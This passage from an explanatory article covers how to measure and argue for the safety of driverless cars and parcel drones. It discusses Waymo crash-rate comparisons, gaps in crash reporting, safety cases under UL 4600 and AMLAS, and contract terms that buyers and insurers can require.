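Communication is also one-way. The FAA generally prohibits small drones from broadcasting over ADS-B, partly because so many of them could saturate the frequencies. It wants a new technology that lets drones and other aircraft exchange information, and plans to set performance standards for it. GAO found that the FAA had not specified who should do what or set technical milestones, and recommended that it do both. The Department of Transportation agreed.

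NTSB officials told GAO that five of the 37 domestic drone incidents they had investigated since 2006 were collisions with crewed aircraft. These five cases do not give a collision rate without a count of encounters between drones and crewed aircraft.

### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

Records for cars are much better because the US regulator NHTSA, under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) describes the order as the only national requirement of this kind.

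The companies must report even minor contact, while most data on human drivers' crashes come from police reports. IIHS researchers therefore kept only the crashes they judged a person would normally have reported to the police, which were 22% of the 736 reported, according to Carrier Management (2026). They could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, because no other operator had published enough mileage data.

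Collision Repair Mag gives both sides of the comparison. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in almost 50 million driverless miles, and human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles:

64 ÷ 50 million ≈ 1.28 crashes per million miles

900,509 ÷ 222 billion ≈ 4.06 crashes per million miles

Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of about 60% to 76% from chance alone because there were only 64 crashes. Judging which crashes to keep adds more uncertainty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar standard and kept 26.8% of the crashes instead of 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its rate would still be about 61% lower. Humans also fail to report many reportable crashes, which biases the comparison against Waymo.

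Waymo's researchers have published peer-reviewed comparisons, and the reinsurer Swiss Re has worked with Waymo on insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the claims results. Waymo also publishes running totals on its website.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Result relative to human drivers |
|---|---|---|
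| Waymo researchers, 2024 (peer-reviewed) | 7.1 million | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer injury crashes |
| Swiss Re with Waymo (insurance claims) | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer bodily-injury claims |
| IIHS, 2026 (independent analysis) | About 50 million | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
| Waymo website, to June 2026 (company claim) | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death |

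The four results use different measures of harm but agree on the general direction, so they are unlikely to be badly wrong about it. They are not independent, though, because they concern one fleet, share many of the same miles and depend on mileage that Waymo supplied. They also apply only to Waymo, on the kinds of road it used. IIHS, for example, left out interstates and freeways.

### What crash reports leave out

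In a single-author preprint, Jang analysed 2,450 crashes from all the companies that report automated driving under NHTSA's order. The paper shows how easily a count can be wrong.

Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. For 2021 to 2024, a search for "None" finds 455 Waymo crashes and only one from all other companies combined. A researcher who took these for all driverless crashes would have a sample made up almost entirely of Waymo's.

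Measuring severity by towing can also make crashes with light damage look worse than they were. In 791 crashes a tow truck took away only the automated car, and in 159 it took the other vehicle. Jang attributes the difference to companies that tow their cars whenever they cannot resume driving by themselves, even after light damage.

About half of the driverless cars that crashed had no passengers, which lowered their injury rate because fewer people were there to be hurt. People were injured in 28% of the driverless crashes that passed a severity threshold, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raises the driverless figure to 44% and closes about 42% of the gap. Nobody rides in a parcel drone, so its operator should count harm to people outside it and not compare its total injuries with those of crewed vehicles.

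The companies also write the crash descriptions, and a reader who relies on these alone will miss some crashes that were reportable to the police. The description mentioned nothing that would have marked the crash as reportable in 7.5% of crashes with a recorded injury and 17.9% of crashes in which an airbag opened.

Changes to the reporting rule can look like changes in safety. According to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, the latest version of the order no longer covers driver-assistance crashes whose only reporting trigger is that the car needed a tow. That version took effect on 16 June 2025, so the number of reported crashes for those cars could fall that month even if the cars were no safer.

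The incidents and miles used to calculate an incident rate have to come from the same operation. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but warns that the miles come only from California while the incidents come from several places. The incident database also includes near misses that no human driver would report. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that IIHS considers the federal system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

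### New cities and new software

In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but its cars had driven only about 555,000 miles there. If they had two crashes over that distance, the true rate could be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times the human rate.

A small sample can also make a fleet look safer than it is. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in the Atlanta area in 8.6 million miles. At the human rate of 0.22 per million miles, drivers would average about 1.9 crashes over that distance and would have none about 15% of the time by chance. The company's figures for all injury crashes in Atlanta are much stronger evidence because such crashes are more common. Waymo says in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) that its results remained robust as it moved into more complex environments.

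Insurers often combine old and new experience with a credibility weight. In its simplest form:

estimate = Z × new rate + (1 − Z) × old rate, where Z = n ÷ (n + k)

Here n is the mileage in the new place, and k is larger the more the insurer trusts the old record. With an old rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, two crashes in 500,000 new miles and k set at 5 million, the estimate is about 1.5 crashes per million miles. If the new city has snow and the old ones had none, k should be much smaller. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* addresses how to price liability when operating conditions change.

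An operator may also suspend service when conditions become too difficult. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) links to a report that Waymo had done so in Atlanta because of floods. That was probably the safe choice, but it leaves the fleet with little experience of driving in floods.

A software update can make a fleet's earlier record less relevant everywhere it flies. Suppose a drone fleet has flown 500,000 clean hours but receives a new perception model every month, and the current model has flown only 20,000 of those hours. The model's own record then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 6,700 hours. The older hours still count for parts that did not change, such as the winch. To count them for the new model, the developer has to argue that the change could not have introduced the failure in question. The update that made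 two Amazon drones switch off in the air shows that such an argument can be badly wrong.

Waymo uses fleet results to measure its effect on road safety, and uses separate internal approval criteria and a safety case to decide whether a particular software release is safe enough.

### Help from remote staff

A fleet's crash rate reflects the help its vehicles receive from people. In a February 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43. It put the typical one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Waymo says its agents respond to requests from the software and do not steer the cars.

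The letter did not give the rate at which the cars request help, but the number of agents limits how much help they can receive. If each agent helps one car at a time, 70 agents can assist 3,000 cars for at most 2.3% of the time, or an average of 84 seconds per car per hour. In 2023, Cruise's chief executive said that its cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time in complex urban areas.

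The delay on the link is only part of the time a car waits for an agent's answer, so a company that wants to prove its staffing is adequate should publish the total time from request to answer. If it later doubles the number of cars per agent, its earlier crash record doesn't show whether the new staffing level is safe.

### A safety case for the parcel drone

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can support claims about events too rare for any fleet to measure, because the developer divides each claim into parts and tests them separately.

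Take the claim that the parcel drone seriously injures someone on the landing mat in no more than one of every five million deliveries. To prove this from the fleet record alone, the operator would need 15 million deliveries without such an injury. The developer could instead argue as follows, with illustrative numbers:

- The mat is occupied at 2 in 1,000 deliveries.
- The camera and the lidar both miss 1 in 100 occupied mats.
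- A parcel that the winch lowers onto a person causes a serious injury 1 time in 100.

0.002 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000002, or one in five million

By the rule of 3/n, the developer can support the second number with 300 independent trials in which a dummy lies or stands on the mat and at least one sensor detects it every time. These trials take weeks instead of decades, but the argument then depends on assumptions that a direct count would not need. The trials have to resemble real gardens, and each number has to remain true when the others are at their worst. A crawling baby is harder to detect than a standing adult and easier to injure, so multiplying the averages would understate the risk to babies.

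The full safety case also needs to cover the rest of the flight. Each assumption in it should have a measure in the logs that would reveal its failure before someone gets hurt.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Warning sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone stays inside its operational volume | Buffer calculation and braking tests | It can brake at 4 m/s² with the heaviest parcel | Weaker braking in ordinary stops |
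| Few mats are occupied | Pilot deliveries | Customers elsewhere behave the same way | More obstructions per 1,000 deliveries in one district |
| Camera and lidar rarely miss the same person | 300 trials with dummies | The trials resemble real gardens | More disagreements between the sensors; people in a random sample of release pictures |
| A lowered parcel rarely injures anyone | Energy calculation and winch tests | The line never moves faster than 0.5 metres a second | Peak line speed above the limit |
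| An operator responds in time when the drone asks for help | Trials with the company's own staff | Staffing and video delay match the trials | Longer response times; more drones per operator |
| The tests apply to the software in use | Release records and repeated tests | Every drone runs the approved version | A different model or settings version in a flight log |

Suppose the operator expands to a district with many young families. In 2,000 deliveries it expects four occupied mats but records 12. If the old rate still applied, a count that high would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, so the operator should revise the rate and recalculate the risk. At the new rate of 6 in 1,000, the estimated injury rate triples to one in about 1.7 million deliveries, and the claim no longer holds.

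When both sensors miss a person, their readings don't disagree, so the operator depends on the sample of release pictures and on complaints, which are slower.

### UL 4600 and AMLAS

The American standards organisation UL first published UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, in 2020. The engineer Philip Koopman led much of the work. The standard lists hazards, common mistakes and kinds of evidence, and the developer has to address each item or explain why it does not apply. An independent assessor then checks the case. The developer also has to define safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims, much like the warning signs in the table.

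Critics object that UL 4600 sets no numerical pass mark, so a developer could write a well-organized safety argument for an unsafe product. Its defenders reply that no single number suits both a delivery drone and a lorry, and that a regulator can set the acceptable risk separately. This is a fair answer if a regulator does so, but otherwise the developer chooses the acceptable risk and may also pay the assessor.

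AMLAS, which researchers at the University of York published in 2021, covers only the machine-learning component. Its name stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages:

1. Define what the model does and how it could contribute to a hazard, such as classifying an occupied mat as clear.
2. Turn this into requirements for the model, for example a maximum miss rate for people of different sizes and postures.
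3. Collect data that meet those requirements, and justify the choice.
4. Train the model and record the decisions made along the way.
5. Verify it on data that the training team has not used.
6. Integrate it into the drone and test it there.

Each stage produces part of a written argument, which for the parcel drone would support the sub-claim about the camera. One weakness is that AMLAS takes its hazards from the wider system's safety analysis. If that analysis leaves out toddlers, the developer can complete all six stages with a model that cannot recognise them. The York team later published companion guidance for whole systems in complex environments, which helps only if someone applies it carefully. AMLAS also leaves people to judge how much data is enough, but it requires them to write down their reasons, which a reviewer can then dispute.

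The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued, as a more basic objection to safety cases in general, that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that agrees with them. One example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people who wrote it assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway.

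Supporters of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's was badly done, and that a good one includes a deliberate search for counterevidence. The parcel company could have a separate team try to get a parcel onto an occupied mat, and reward the team if it succeeds. The warning signs in the logs also help find counterevidence, because the developer has to say in advance what would prove the argument wrong.

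### What buyers and insurers ask for

A town or hospital that buys drones usually cannot build a safety case itself, so it has to get the evidence from the supplier. Existing practice still focuses on the airframe and the pilot. Donarski told Help Net Security that after a crash, insurers want the maintenance log, the total motor runtime, the number of battery charges and proof of the pilot's certificate. Auditors compare spending with flight time. An operator could provide all of this without knowing which perception model was on the drone.

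A drone buyer can adapt terms from other contracts and from rules for other vehicles. UN Regulation No. 156, on software updates for road vehicles, requires manufacturers to identify the software versions that matter for approval and to assess whether an update affects that approval. A drone contract could require the supplier to name the model, its settings and the test report for every release, and to record the version in each flight log.

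Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, an insurer may limit what it pays owners who failed to install software updates they knew, or ought to have known, were critical to safety. A drone operator facing a similar term would need the supplier to identify critical updates clearly, and would need proof that each drone had installed them.

US Office of Management and Budget memorandum M-25-22 (2025) recommends that public agencies' contracts include terms on continued testing and monitoring of AI, and on notice before a vendor adds new AI features. Notice matters because a supplier may regard lowering a hazard threshold as a minor change, even though it could make more of a hospital's medicine deliveries late.

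Military contracts are stricter about notifying the buyer of faults. A standard US defence clause on potential safety issues, DFARS 252.246-7003, requires contractors to report certain defects within 72 hours of learning of them. Another, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires contractors to preserve images of affected computer systems for at least 90 days after a cyber incident and to give the defence department access for forensic analysis. A buyer of parcel drones could ask for the same access after an injury, including the pictures and the software needed to replay the decision, because it may otherwise be unable to read its own log without the supplier.

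Directive 3000.09 requires developers to run regression tests after a change to an autonomous weapon, repeating earlier tests to find out whether the change broke something that used to work. For a learned model, these tests should check which errors are new as well as the average score. Suppose a new version of the parcel drone's model corrects 40 old errors on a set of stored pictures but makes five new ones. If all five are on pictures of children in raincoats, the buyer should refuse the new version until the developer has corrected those errors.

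A buyer can also require the supplier to install each update on a few drones first, while the rest of the fleet keeps flying the version already tested. If the update introduces a fault that appears once in 1,000 flights, there is a 95% chance that it will appear within about 3,000 combined flights by those few drones.
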